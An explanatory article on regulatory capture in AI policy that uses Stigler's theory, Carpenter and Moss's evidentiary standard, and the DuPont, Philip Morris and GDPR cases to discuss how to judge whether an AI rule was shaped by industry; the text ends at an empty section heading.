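# Regulatory capture in AI policy: how to tell industry-shaped rules from genuine safety regulation

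## What is regulatory capture, and who says it is happening in AI?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence on policymakers leads to policy that goes against the public interest. Scholars developed the idea in the twentieth century while studying American railways, airlines and other regulated industries. In debates over AI regulation, critics now use it in two opposite ways. Some say that the largest AI companies want strict rules because they would keep smaller rivals out. Others say that the AI industry weakens or blocks rules that would protect the public.

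Companies influence nearly every rule that applies to them, but influence alone is not capture. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as an industry intentionally acting to turn regulation away from the public interest and toward its own, and doing so consistently or repeatedly. Profiting from a rule doesn't prove capture, because the company may have been lucky or the rule may also serve the public, as a seatbelt law does while benefiting seatbelt makers. Lobbying doesn't prove it either, since a company can lobby for something the public needs. People disagree about what the public needs, so Carpenter's standard of proof begins with a stated account of it that others can challenge.

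Some industry influence is useful, because the people who build AI know things that officials don't. In *Debatable*, a column on the news site Semafor, Chalfant (2026) collected the views of three advocates on how far AI companies should shape the rules. One of them, Vivek Chilukuri of the think tank Center for a New American Security, said that governments are so far behind that they often don't know which questions to ask. He said companies have distinct knowledge of the abilities and risks that emerge in new models, and of how well the tests for them work. He argued that rules that ignored this knowledge would at best fail and might do harm. But a company can easily influence an official who depends on it for facts, and a single meeting can be both a briefing and a lobbying visit.

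### Stigler's theory

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, came to the subject by studying the regulation of electric utilities with Claire Friedland. They found no evidence that it had lowered prices for consumers, according to ProMarket (2022), a publication of the university's Stigler Center. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit.

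Stigler treated regulation as a product that politicians supply and industries buy. Industries want it because the state can compel people, which no company can do. An industry can ask the state for a cash subsidy, control over the entry of new rivals, or fixed prices that stop its members from undercutting one another. It can also ask for curbs on substitutes, as when butter producers want the state to suppress margarine, or for help to products that people buy along with its own.

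Stigler thought that most industries would rather have control of entry than cash subsidies. He estimated that American import quotas on petroleum cost the public $5 billion or more a year, and that the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. Refiners preferred the quotas, he argued, because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer to refining. He also pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal airline regulator, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In AI, a compulsory government licence for training large models would be a control of entry, and a ban on publishing models for others to run would curb a substitute for the models that companies sell. Whether either rule would also be capture depends on what it did for the public.

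A democracy goes along with this, even though the losers far outnumber the winners, partly because each loser loses so little. The oil quotas cost some 200 million Americans $5 billion a year, or about $25 each. Hardly anyone will study trade policy or change their vote to save $25, but a refiner with a fortune at stake will happily pay for a lobbyist. Stigler argues that elections do little to correct this imbalance, because people vote for a representative who decides on hundreds of matters and have no separate vote on oil. A representative who turns down ten large industries can expect all ten to work for a more obliging successor, and he can't hold his seat with the combined support of everyone who mildly dislikes oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary navy shipyards. A political party also needs votes and resources such as campaign contributions and fund-raising, and the industries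 can offer both.

Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that part of this argument came from the economist Mancur Olson. In 1965, Olson argued that large groups organise badly because each member gains from a success whether or not she helped, so most members leave the work to someone else. In a small group, each member's share of the gain can be large enough to justify the effort.

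It is less clear how much of this is true. Stigler himself said that industries do not get everything they want, and one of his qualifications fits poorly with how people now use his theory. He observed that small firms often do better in politics than in the market, because they too have political strength. Under the original oil quotas, for example, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily oil input and the largest only 3.8 percent. Stigler's theory therefore doesn't imply that regulation always favours the biggest companies in an industry.

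Stigler's statistical evidence was also thin. He found that American states in the early 1930s set looser weight limits for trucks where railway hauls were longer, and he took this as a sign of railway influence, since trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances. Carrigan and Coglianese answer that states with long hauls may have had fewer people per square mile, which would have made heavy trucks less dangerous there, so the limits could also reflect a concern for road safety. Later events also counted against the theory. Within about a decade the United States had deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, and had imposed environmental rules that business opposed. Another Chicago economist, Sam Peltzman, revised the theory in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* so that regulators no longer serve a single economic interest exclusively, and he reports that Stigler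 had reached the same conclusion. The theory's account of who organises and why survives, and it gives reason to suspect capture in a given case but falls far short of demonstrating it.

### Weaker rules, shared outlooks and degrees of capture

The industries Stigler described mostly wanted regulation. Carpenter and Moss call this entry-barrier capture, in which established firms obtain strict rules that keep competitors out. They distinguish it from what Carpenter named corrosive capture, in which firms weaken, delay or prevent rules that would serve the public. They think most of the plausible cases of recent decades are corrosive. One of their examples is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the federally chartered banks and savings institutions they supervised.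 The rulings hurt borrowers, who lost the protection of those laws, rather than new entrants.

Regulators can also be captured without money or threats. James Kwak, a contributor to the same volume, uses the term cultural capture for cases in which regulators come to share the industry's outlook, perhaps without noticing. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, predicted this in an 1892 letter. He advised a railway president not to seek the end of the new federal railway commission, because such a body would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things" as it grew older. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which historians have long quoted as proof of early capture, shows only what Olney expected. As with any other kind of capture, they count a shared outlook as capture only if it harms the public and the firms set out to create it. This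 matters for AI, where regulators and companies will often hire from the same small pool of experts. Officials may agree with engineers because they have absorbed the industry's assumptions or because the engineers are right.

Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a safety rule would have a net public benefit of 100, and lobbying reduces this to 40. Carpenter and Moss call that weak capture, because the public is still better off with the rule than without it. If lobbying reduced the benefit to minus 10, the capture would be strong, and the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one. The distinction depends only on the outcome, so capture can be weak even if the regulator acts entirely for the industry's sake. Carpenter and Moss stress this because critics often conclude that a rule should be repealed just because industry influenced it. That is bad advice when capture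 is weak, and when capture is corrosive, the sensible remedy may well be a stricter rule.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler's account mostly leaves out people who want a rule because they think it is right. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had reviewed proposed regulations for the federal government in the 1970s, was surprised to find that companies were sometimes afraid he would succeed in getting rid of rules that cost them money. He offered an explanation in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, published in 1983 when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. His example was the American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws closed their competitors for a day.

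Sixteen years later, Yandle stated the theory more carefully in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. He argued that social regulation lasts when both groups demand it. The moral campaigners give politicians a respectable reason to act, and the commercial beneficiaries put up some of their expected profits to help pass the bill. Yandle added that bootleggers care more about a rule's details than its principle. A Baptist might well support a ban on Sunday drinking, but a bootlegger would not, because he wants less competition and as many drinkers as possible.

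Yandle therefore looked for evidence in the details. The Clean Air Act of 1977 required all new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers, expensive devices that clean the exhaust, even if a plant burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did eastern producers of dirty, high-sulphur coal, because their western competitors had lost the advantage of a cleaner product. The signs Yandle listed include rules that prescribe a particular technology, standards that are stricter for new plants than for old ones, and grandfather clauses, which exempt what already exists.

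Yandle's theory is about how a rule gets enough support to pass and survive, and a rule with greedy supporters may still be a good one. People who use his phrase in arguments about AI sometimes miss this and treat finding a bootlegger as proof that the Baptists were wrong. The scrubber requirement looks bad because the wish for clean air doesn't easily explain one of its details, the scrubber on a plant that burned clean coal.

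### The parties in AI policy

*Frontier developers* train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though each law defines the term differently. They are usually suspected of both kinds of capture because they can afford to lobby and are large enough to absorb fixed compliance costs, the costs of obeying a rule that stay the same whatever the firm's size.

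*Open-weight developers* publish the trained parameters of their models so that others can run and modify them. Meta did this with its Llama models. A company can be both a frontier developer and an open-weight developer. After publication, the developer cannot monitor how people use the model or withdraw it, so a rule that holds the original developer responsible for later uses is much harder on an open-weight company than on a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

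Start-ups vary more than people assume in political arguments about them. Some train their own models, and a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of their budget than of OpenAI's. Many others build products on a model rented from a frontier developer, and a duty that falls only on the developer may raise their price slightly or not affect them at all. Deployers are organisations that use AI systems, such as a hospital that reads scans with one or an employer that sorts job applications. Their main concern is often whether the law puts a duty on them or on the system's supplier.

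Investors own shares in some or all of these businesses, and their interests depend on which ones they own. Industry money also goes into elections. Chalfant reports that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all begun spending on politics, and that Leading the Future, a pro-AI super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), backed five Democrats in the House of Representatives in one week of April 2026. Civil society groups include consumer and civil rights organisations, AI safety groups and campaigns against corporate influence. If AI policy has Baptists in Yandle's sense, most of them probably belong to these groups, though company staff can hold moral views just as sincerely.

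### The two charges

The charge of entry-barrier capture is that large AI companies welcome strict rules, or help to write them, because the rules will hurt smaller competitors more. Anthropic and OpenAI faced this suspicion when they asked for regulation in September 2026. Dickinson (2026), a law professor at the University of Nebraska, makes a more general case in *Law Proofing the Future*. He argues that legislatures and agencies are open to capture by their best-organised constituents, which in this field are the big technology companies. Because poorly designed restrictions on technology concentrate benefits and spread costs thinly, companies like Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules that should constrain them. He would leave most problems to the general law of fraud, contract and injury, which courts can apply to AI as they did to earlier inventions. This is Stigler's and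 Olson's reasoning, and it has the same limitation. It predicts capture from the way politics works, so it gives grounds for suspicion about any AI law, but it doesn't show that a particular law is captured, or captured so badly that the public would be better off without it.

The charge of corrosive capture is that the industry uses its money and its access to officials to get weak rules or none. Jeff Hauser, who runs the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence on government, comes close to making this charge in Chalfant's column. He was responding to a blueprint for government regulation of AI that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had published that week. Hauser said that corporations exist to enrich their shareholders, that their claims to serve the public therefore count for nothing, and that "AI companies should be the subjects of regulation, rather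 than its author". He does not say that rules written by the companies would be too weak, though that is the usual fear, and his premise about shareholders would equally support the suspicion that the rules would be strict in ways that suit the companies. Nathan Leamer, whose group Build American AI is affiliated with Leading the Future, told Chalfant that keeping the builders of AI at arm's length would produce ignorant policy and obsolete rules. This does not really answer Hauser, who had already granted that the government should collect as much information from companies as it can, and who objects to letting them draft the rules.

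## What evidence would show that a rule was captured?

To accuse the AI industry of capturing a rule, in either direction, is to claim that the rule would have served the public better if companies had not influenced it. Nobody can observe the rule that would have existed without that influence, so Carpenter and Moss ask the accuser for three things: an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, a shift in policy away from that account and towards what the industry wants, and deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. They call this the gold standard for diagnosing capture. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter, 2014) explains why so little of the research meets it.

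### What the accuser has to show

Anyone alleging capture must first give an account of the public interest, because without one we can't tell whether the policy moved toward it or away from it. Carpenter and Moss don't require a particular account. Some people would use the repeated choices of voters and their representatives, and others would add up costs and benefits as welfare economists do. Writing on ProMarket, Carpenter also suggests using what Congress intended in the statutes it passed. Whichever account the accuser picks must be "defeasible", meaning that evidence or argument could defeat it. "AI should benefit everyone" is useless as a benchmark, since supporters of almost any rule can claim that it meets this standard. A usable benchmark would be "Developers should test their most capable models for help with biological weapons before release, and outsiders should check the results",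 because an opponent could show that the tests miss the danger or cost more than it warrants.

The next step is to compare the actual rule with the benchmark. Suppose a bill required outside testers, but the final law let developers test their own models. Developers would presumably like the change, but it moves the rule away from the public interest only if outside testing would have worked. If no competent outside testers existed, the legislature may have corrected a mistake.

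How much an industry gains from a rule also depends on what the rule is compared with. Cary Coglianese illustrates this in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, by imagining an industry that persuades a regulator to weaken its planned standards, so that they cost companies billions of dollars instead of tens of billions. The companies are better off than under the original plan but billions worse off than with no regulation. Either comparison can be reasonable, but an accuser who doesn't specify one will find industry gains almost anywhere.

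The hardest part is tying the shift to the industry. Coglianese points out that we can observe lobbying but have to infer its influence by estimating what officials would have done without it. Officials may also have helped a company by mistake, or because their agency had drifted from its purpose. Useful evidence would be something like a company's internal plan to weaken a testing clause, followed by its proposed wording, and then the same wording in a law whose drafters had earlier rejected it on the merits. Carpenter and Moss admit that requiring proof of intent may miss some real cases, but they accept that risk because they think people currently diagnose capture far too often.

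Hardly any case meets this standard. Carpenter and Moss think the closest is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the airline regulator that Stigler criticised for keeping out new carriers. In 1975 Donald Baker, an antitrust official at the Justice Department, told a Senate subcommittee that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion to favour the people they were supposed to regulate. Even here, Carpenter and Moss say, it is hard to prove that the airlines' own efforts caused the policy. Philip Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book, takes this as an admission that probably no case satisfies the definition without controversy. The standard is therefore more useful for reporting what an accuser has established than for deciding whether a rule was captured. Someone who has shown a harmful shift in policy but no industry action has established only that the rule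 is bad. Evidence of lobbying isn't enough either if policy didn't shift.

Even complete proof of capture wouldn't settle what to do about a rule, because the capture may be weak. Someone seeking repeal also has to estimate how much the public loses through capture and show that this loss outweighs the rule's benefits. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, suspect that cases where it does are quite rare.

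### Evidence that falls short

Stigler wrote in 1975 that scholars should deduce the truly intended effects of a policy from its actual effects. But every regulation moves money from some people to others. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who warned that a search for winners, and for organisations that represent them, is "virtually certain to succeed".

In 1987 the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas reported that workplace safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small firms and on industries in southern states, and called the result predation by regulation. W. Kip Viscusi argued similarly about the federal standard for cotton dust. Large firms stopped asking for changes once they complied with it, and he presumed this was because the cost of complying now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss don't deny that he could be right. But a rule can also last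 because the American legislative process makes any change difficult, or because the public likes it. If a testing requirement falls harder on start-ups than on OpenAI, that is a reason to look for capture, and perhaps to change the rule, but OpenAI may have had no part in shaping it.

A match between what a company wanted and what it got is slightly better evidence. But according to Carpenter, ordinary political representation or a coincidence between industry and public interests can also produce a match, among other things. The Minerals Management Service, the federal agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, shows how hard it can be to distinguish capture from these other causes. Some of its officials had taken bribes and excessive gifts from the companies they regulated, and the agency had rushed to open more of the Gulf of Mexico to drilling.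 Yet Christopher Carrigan, whose study Wallach summarises, found a broad public consensus for prioritising energy production.

A regulator may also lean towards industry while honestly trying to serve the public. In a model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, which Moss and Carpenter discuss, officials who oversee a complex activity need specialised information that only the companies have. The officials' decisions then tend to favour the companies, but the public may still be better off than under a ban or no regulation. This seems likely to happen in AI, so industry-friendly decisions by an AI regulator would be weak evidence of capture.

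Documents look more promising because they can reveal intent. Olney's letter about the railway commission is about as damaging as such a document can be. He predicted that the commission would come to share the railways' view, and wrote that it satisfied the popular clamour for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He concluded that the wise course was "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it".

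To show that Olney's hope came true, a historian would need the commission's later decisions, an account of what it should have decided, and some evidence that the railways caused the difference. A memo in which an AI executive hoped that a licensing law would eliminate open-weight rivals would likewise be evidence of motive, but it would not prove that the company had distorted the law or its enforcement.

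Historical evidence sometimes contradicts a claim of capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and scholars came to treat this as a classic case of incumbents keeping rivals off the air. David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record. According to Wallach's summary, radio engineers had feared interference, manufacturers had worried that existing sets would become obsolete, and amateurs had not wanted to lose more frequencies to commercial stations. The broadcasters, who had been blamed for the decision, were split, and some of them gave expansion its strongest support.

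### How much a company's support should count

A company's support for a rule is weak evidence of capture, but it should still change a reasonable person's estimate, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer sees a 30 percent chance that a strict AI bill is a case of entry-barrier capture. She thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the leading companies would support the bill if it were captured, and a 40 percent chance if it were not, since companies also support rules for innocent reasons. If the companies then announce their support, her estimate of the chance of capture should rise to about 46 percent.

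P(capture, given support) = (0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 0.46

Among a hundred such bills, 30 would be captured, and the companies would support 24 of them. They would also support 28 of the other 70. So 24 of the 52 bills with company support would be captured, or about 46 percent. The companies' support gives the observer good reason to be more suspicious than before, but she should still think it slightly more likely than not that the bill wasn't captured.

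How far a company's support should move her estimate depends on the ratio between the 80 percent chance that companies would support a captured bill and the 40 percent chance that they would support one they hadn't captured. If the two chances were equal, their support would tell her nothing and she should stay at 30 percent. If the second were only 10 percent, she should go up to 77 percent. People who argue about whether a company's support is suspicious are often disagreeing about how likely companies are to support a bill they haven't captured. In the original example, a lack of support would bring her down to 12.5 percent, though it shouldn't reassure her about corrosive capture.

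Further evidence works the same way. If she then found an internal document ten times as likely to exist under capture as without it, her estimate should rise from 46 to about 90 percent, provided the document added new information. A memo that only recorded the company's decision to support the bill would add none, because she already knew the company supported it.

### DuPont and the limits on CFCs

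DuPont was the world's largest maker of CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont resisted regulation for about a decade, and helped organise a trade association to fight a 1980 federal proposal to extend limits on CFCs beyond spray cans. In September 1986 it declared its support for a United Nations protocol to limit emissions worldwide, saying that this would be prudent, although it still saw no immediate hazard at current emission levels.

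DuPont had an obvious commercial reason to support restrictions on CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that the American retreat from CFC spray cans had left producers with too much capacity and kept real prices flat for more than a decade. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs, and few companies had the skill to make them. Customers would not pay that much while cheap CFCs were on sale, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs. By 1988 the head of DuPont's CFC division spoke of "a billion-pound market", according to Dialogue Earth.

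The patents on CFCs expired in the 1940s, according to a timeline in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998), so their expiry can hardly explain why the industry changed its mind in 1986. One popular version of the charge nevertheless gives this as the motive. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* quotes Mostafa Tolba, a former head of the UN Environment Programme, as saying that the industry supported the treaty because patents no longer protected CFCs.

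DuPont had a motive and acted on it by persuading CFC users and other producers to support its position. The charge of entry-barrier capture still fails, because policy didn't move away from the public interest. A sensible benchmark in 1986 was that governments should cut CFC emissions enough to protect the ozone layer. Later findings could have undermined that benchmark, since scientists were still arguing about whether industrial chlorine had caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. Instead, aircraft measurements in 1987 linked chlorine to the hole, and a scientific panel reported in 1988 that the northern hemisphere was losing ozone too.

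The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required a 50 percent cut in CFC production, and its London revisions of 1990 set a timetable for ending it by 2000. The treaty has since halted 99 percent of the world's production of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). DuPont helped move policy towards the public interest and expected to profit from it.

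The case that DuPont weakened the treaty is stronger. The company wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition when the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted ten, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that it preferred a watered-down international agreement to stricter rules at home. Falkner (2005) calls the 1987 agreement a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution. But blaming DuPont for this would require showing that governments would have agreed on something stronger without its support, and European producers were pushing for limits that let their output keep growing.

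DuPont didn't get everything it wanted afterwards either. In 1990 Congress imposed a windfall profits tax on CFCs. It also limited HCFCs, less ozone-damaging substitutes that DuPont had planned to use to meet as much as 40 percent of future demand. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning, or to processes that needed no cleaning, without waiting for DuPont's replacement. The big chemical companies did gain at the expense of small producers, especially in developing countries. That fits the pattern Stigler described, but the public also needed the rule.

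### Philip Morris and the tobacco law of 2009

The tobacco case is harder to judge. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over how companies make and market cigarettes. Philip Morris supported the law. The company had 50.4 percent of the American market at the end of 2008, according to a Washington Examiner column, *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’*. R.J. Reynolds, a major rival, opposed the law, The Washington Times (2009) reported.

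Much of the suspicion concerns advertising. Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks* lists the restrictions, which include a ban on brand sponsorship of sporting events and limits on colour and pictures in many advertisements. These plausibly hurt challengers more than Philip Morris, whose Marlboro brand smokers already know. R.J. Reynolds and several other companies challenged the restrictions in court that August, but Philip Morris did not join them. Wallach finds it easy to read Philip Morris's lobbying as an attempt to keep out upstart competitors.

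This case also has more evidence of planning than most capture stories. *Thank You for Regulating* (2014) cites research that describes Philip Morris as aggressively pursuing FDA regulation from 2000. It also cites an industry memo from that year supporting "sensible regulation", which would respect adults' right to smoke and guide companies towards less risky products. A 1999 internal Philip Morris presentation called it desirable to work with regulators on unanswered scientific questions, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke*. These documents show that the company acted deliberately, but are less clear about whether it intended the public to be worse off.

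Whether the public lost depends on the clause. The advertising limits that look convenient for Philip Morris were ones the FDA had tried to impose itself in the 1990s, against the industry's opposition. If that attempt is the benchmark, the law moved closer to it. Other clauses went against what health advocates wanted. *Compromise or Capitulation?*, a 2009 critique, objected that the law preempted state and local rules on matters such as product standards and labelling, and described preemption as a key industry strategy. It also objected that requiring the FDA to consider technical achievability and the risk of creating demand for contraband would give companies grounds for years of lawsuits.

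Years of lawsuits did follow, though they only partly support the critics. The FDA proposed large picture warnings for cigarette packs in 2011, companies sued, and an appeals court struck the warnings down in 2012. The agency issued a new set in 2020, and litigation was still delaying it in December 2022, according to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*. But the companies challenged the first set on free speech grounds, which they could also have done under a stronger statute.

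Cigarette makers also tried to use new regulation to escape a court's authority. A federal court had found that they violated the racketeering statute, in a case about deceiving the public over the health effects of smoking, and had placed them under injunctions, according to a filing published by the US Department of Justice (2011). The companies argued that the new regulatory framework "extinguishes the court's jurisdiction over this case", CSP Daily News reported.

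The evidence that big firms gained consists of forecasts. In 2009, Partnership to End Addiction reported that some experts thought the law might force out smaller tobacco companies. A Citigroup analyst said at the time that competition from small discount brands was the main threat to the industry's profits. Like Olney's letter, these predictions show only what informed people expected, not what happened.

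The tobacco law is most likely a case of weak capture. Congress gave the FDA new powers but added clauses that weakened them, and Philip Morris probably wanted some of those clauses. To prove capture, someone would have to trace a clause, such as the one on preemption, to the company's lobbying and show that Congress would otherwise have left it out. It would be harder to argue that the company caused the law as a whole, because similar bills had passed the Senate in 2004 and the House in 2008 with strong bipartisan support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009).

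### When people disagree about the public interest

A benchmark was fairly easy to find in both of these cases because nearly everyone wants fewer people to get cancer. In AI, people disagree about the goal, and Wei and colleagues found 14 different goals for regulation in their interviews. People who fear a catastrophe from a future model may see a licence for training large models as the least a government should require, while people who fear that a few companies will control the technology may see it as the thing to prevent. Coglianese observes a similar split over regulation in general, with the left seeing capture in weak laws and the right in strict laws that burden small firms and newcomers.

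People also tend to see capture when they lose. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, asked interest groups that had taken part in making 41 FDA regulations and guidance documents whether the process had been captured. Even when given a common definition, groups that had failed to achieve their goals were more likely to say yes. Some of them may have been right, since capture would produce losers too. But losing groups are likely to complain of capture whether or not it happened, so their complaints are only weak evidence of it.

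Wallach draws a harsher conclusion. He thinks the word "capture" lets people avoid hard arguments about values, because once they call an agency captured, they can dismiss its defenders as tools of special interests. He would rather they criticised policies on their merits. Richard Posner, a judge who contributed to Carpenter and Moss's book, wondered whether scholars should retire the term.

Carpenter and Moss reply that an accuser can investigate capture without first settling what the public interest is, but must state an account of it and defend it, so that others can attack it. This answers much of Wallach's complaint, which is aimed at people who skip that step. It also makes the verdict conditional on the account chosen. An investigator who takes the aim to be preventing catastrophic misuse might find that a certain clause moved the law away from that aim and that the companies caused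 the change. A reader who rejects the aim can still accept the findings about the clause.

An accusation of capture claims both that a rule fails the public interest and that industry influence is the reason. The reason matters because it affects the remedy. Better advice might be enough if officials weakened the rule because they misunderstood the technology, but if they weakened it because a company pressed them to, the company will probably press them again when they revise it.

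Some clauses would also fail under very different views of the public interest. Suppose a licensing law exempted every model already on sale, whatever it could do. Someone worried about catastrophe would object that the law exempted dangerous models, while someone worried about market concentration would object that it burdened newcomers but not incumbents. They might never agree on whether to require a licence, but both could see that the exemption was a bad idea, and it would then be worth finding out who had asked for it.

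Carpenter suggests using statutory intent as the benchmark. This avoids some of the dispute when an agency is carrying out a law, because the legislature has already chosen the aim. It helps less when the argument is over a bill, as it often is in AI, because an industry that captured the statute would also have captured the benchmark. Legislatures can also choose conflicting aims, as Carrigan found they had for the Minerals Management Service.

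Even accusers who state their benchmark may have chosen it after seeing who won. They can guard against this by writing it down before they look at the lobbying records and by applying it to rules their own side supports.

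## Why would an AI company ask to be regulated?

An AI company may want rules for several reasons, some of them harmless. The most troubling is that a rule can hurt the company's competitors more than it hurts the company.

### How a rule can raise rivals' costs

An AI company might ask to be regulated because the rules would burden its smaller competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, after a 1983 paper by Steven Salop and David Scheffman. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to write a safety plan, pay for outside tests and employ people to deal with the regulator, and that complying costs $5 million a year whatever the developer's size. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.025 percent of it on compliance. A start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend 25 percent, and might well close.

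The large company also loses $5 million, so it gains only if it picks up enough of the start-up's customers. If it makes 25 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it needs another $20 million in sales to break even, which is the start-up's entire revenue. If four other large developers also paid the $5 million and all five shared the customers equally, the law would have to close five such start-ups before any of them broke even. A large company may therefore have no reason to want a fixed cost, even if the cost is trivial to it.

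A cost that grows with sales, such as a charge of 5 percent of revenue, would give neither company an obvious advantage. The large company would pay $1 billion and the start-up would pay $1 million.

*Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2024) models when large firms should want stricter rules. Firms in the model differ in productivity, and a regulation can raise both the fixed cost of selling in a country and the cost of each unit. Stricter rules directly reduce every firm's profit, but they also drive out the least productive firms, which leaves more customers for the rest. For the largest firms, those customers can be worth more than the cost of compliance, provided that the rule mainly raises fixed costs. No firm lobbies for a rule that raises only unit costs. The regulation also reduces some harm to the public, such as pollution. Capture in this model makes rules too strict,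 because a government that favours large firms reduces the harm further than one that cares only about consumers.

### What companies write in their lobbying reports

Macedoni and Weinberger tested the model on the reports American lobbyists were legally required to file from 1999 to 2020. From about 2.3 million reports, they kept the 127,850 that concerned relevant kinds of regulation and came from companies whose accounts they could look up. Most reports only list the bills a lobbyist discussed, and searching for the word "support" doesn't help much, because a company may support a resolution to strike down a pollution rule. So they read 3,086 reports themselves and used their classifications to train two statistical models, which classified the rest. Of the reports they read, 1,434 showed support for stricter rules, 387 showed opposition, and the others showed no clear position.

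Among companies in the same sector and year, larger ones were more likely to support stricter rules, whether size was measured by sales, employment or market share. The link was stronger in concentrated industries, where the remaining companies gain more when a competitor leaves. In separate analyses of manufacturing, trade and information, the economists found the link in trade and information.

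The effect in this version of the paper was tiny, however. A company with ten times the sales of another was only about 0.3 percentage points more likely to support stricter rules. Macedoni and Weinberger (2026) have since revised *Lobbying for Regulations*, using large language models to classify more than 20,000 reports, and the effect is now much bigger. On ProMarket they report that a company at the 75th percentile of sales is 12 percentage points more likely to support strict rules than one at the 25th, if both have the same amount of capital. In both versions, companies with higher sales are more likely to support strict rules, but the estimate changes so much with the method that it is a poor guide to how large the effect is.

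Classification seems to be the weak point in this research. One model in the 2024 version found support for stricter rules in 97 percent of the reports it could classify, compared with 79 percent of those the economists classified by hand. *Companies don't always oppose regulation*, an investment blog post about the same research, puts the share at about two-thirds. The 2024 paper also reports that ExxonMobil backed stricter rules in every case where its position was clear. That is surprising enough to suggest that companies are more willing to record support than opposition in a public document.

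Large companies might also support rules to influence the details, advertise their quality or improve their reputation. Macedoni and Weinberger say on ProMarket that they tested these explanations and that none accounts for the link between company size and support for rules. Their tests rely on indirect measures, such as research spending and ratings of social and environmental conduct, none of which shows whether a company's managers thought a rule was right.

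The study's implications for AI are unclear. Companies with a lot of physical capital and debt tended to oppose stricter rules, while those with mostly intangible assets tended to support them. A frontier developer has intangible models but needs enormous data centres to train and run them. The data also stop in 2020 and cover only publicly traded companies, so they include neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

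### Market concentration after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how companies process personal data, is a better guide to how strict rules affect a digital industry. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the suppliers that websites use for tasks such as placing advertisements and measuring visitors. Throughout 2018 they visited more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which suppliers each site contacted. A week after enforcement began on 25 May, the average number of suppliers per website had fallen by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so the market became 17 percent more concentrated, and Google and Facebook accounted for the increase.

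By the end of the year, both figures had returned to their earlier levels, though advertising remained 6.3 percent more concentrated than before the law. The rebound is hard to interpret because websites had already been adding suppliers for years, and some may have relaxed when they saw that nobody was enforcing the law. European regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020.

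Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, before and after the GDPR took effect. Google's share of the whole market rose by about 0.3 percentage points, from 29.7 percent. Its share rose by 1.4 points in analytics and 0.4 in advertising, but fell by 1.1 points in video and audio players. Google lost business too, though less than its competitors did in the markets where its share grew. Peukert and colleagues caution that the GDPR may not have caused these changes, because other events may have coincided with it. They found that piracy websites, which had little reason to obey the law, did not change their use of suppliers significantly.

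Liability, more than fixed costs, may explain Google's gains under the GDPR. A website can share liability for what its suppliers do with personal data, so a large supplier with good lawyers looks like a safer choice. An AI law could have the same effect. A hospital that had to answer for its diagnostic software might prefer to buy from Google, even if the law exempted start-ups from its paperwork.

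These findings don't show that the GDPR was a case of capture, because the studies measured only what happened to the market. Peukert and colleagues also found a lasting fall in third-party cookies, which let companies track people across websites, so the public got some of what the law promised.

### Other reasons to want rules

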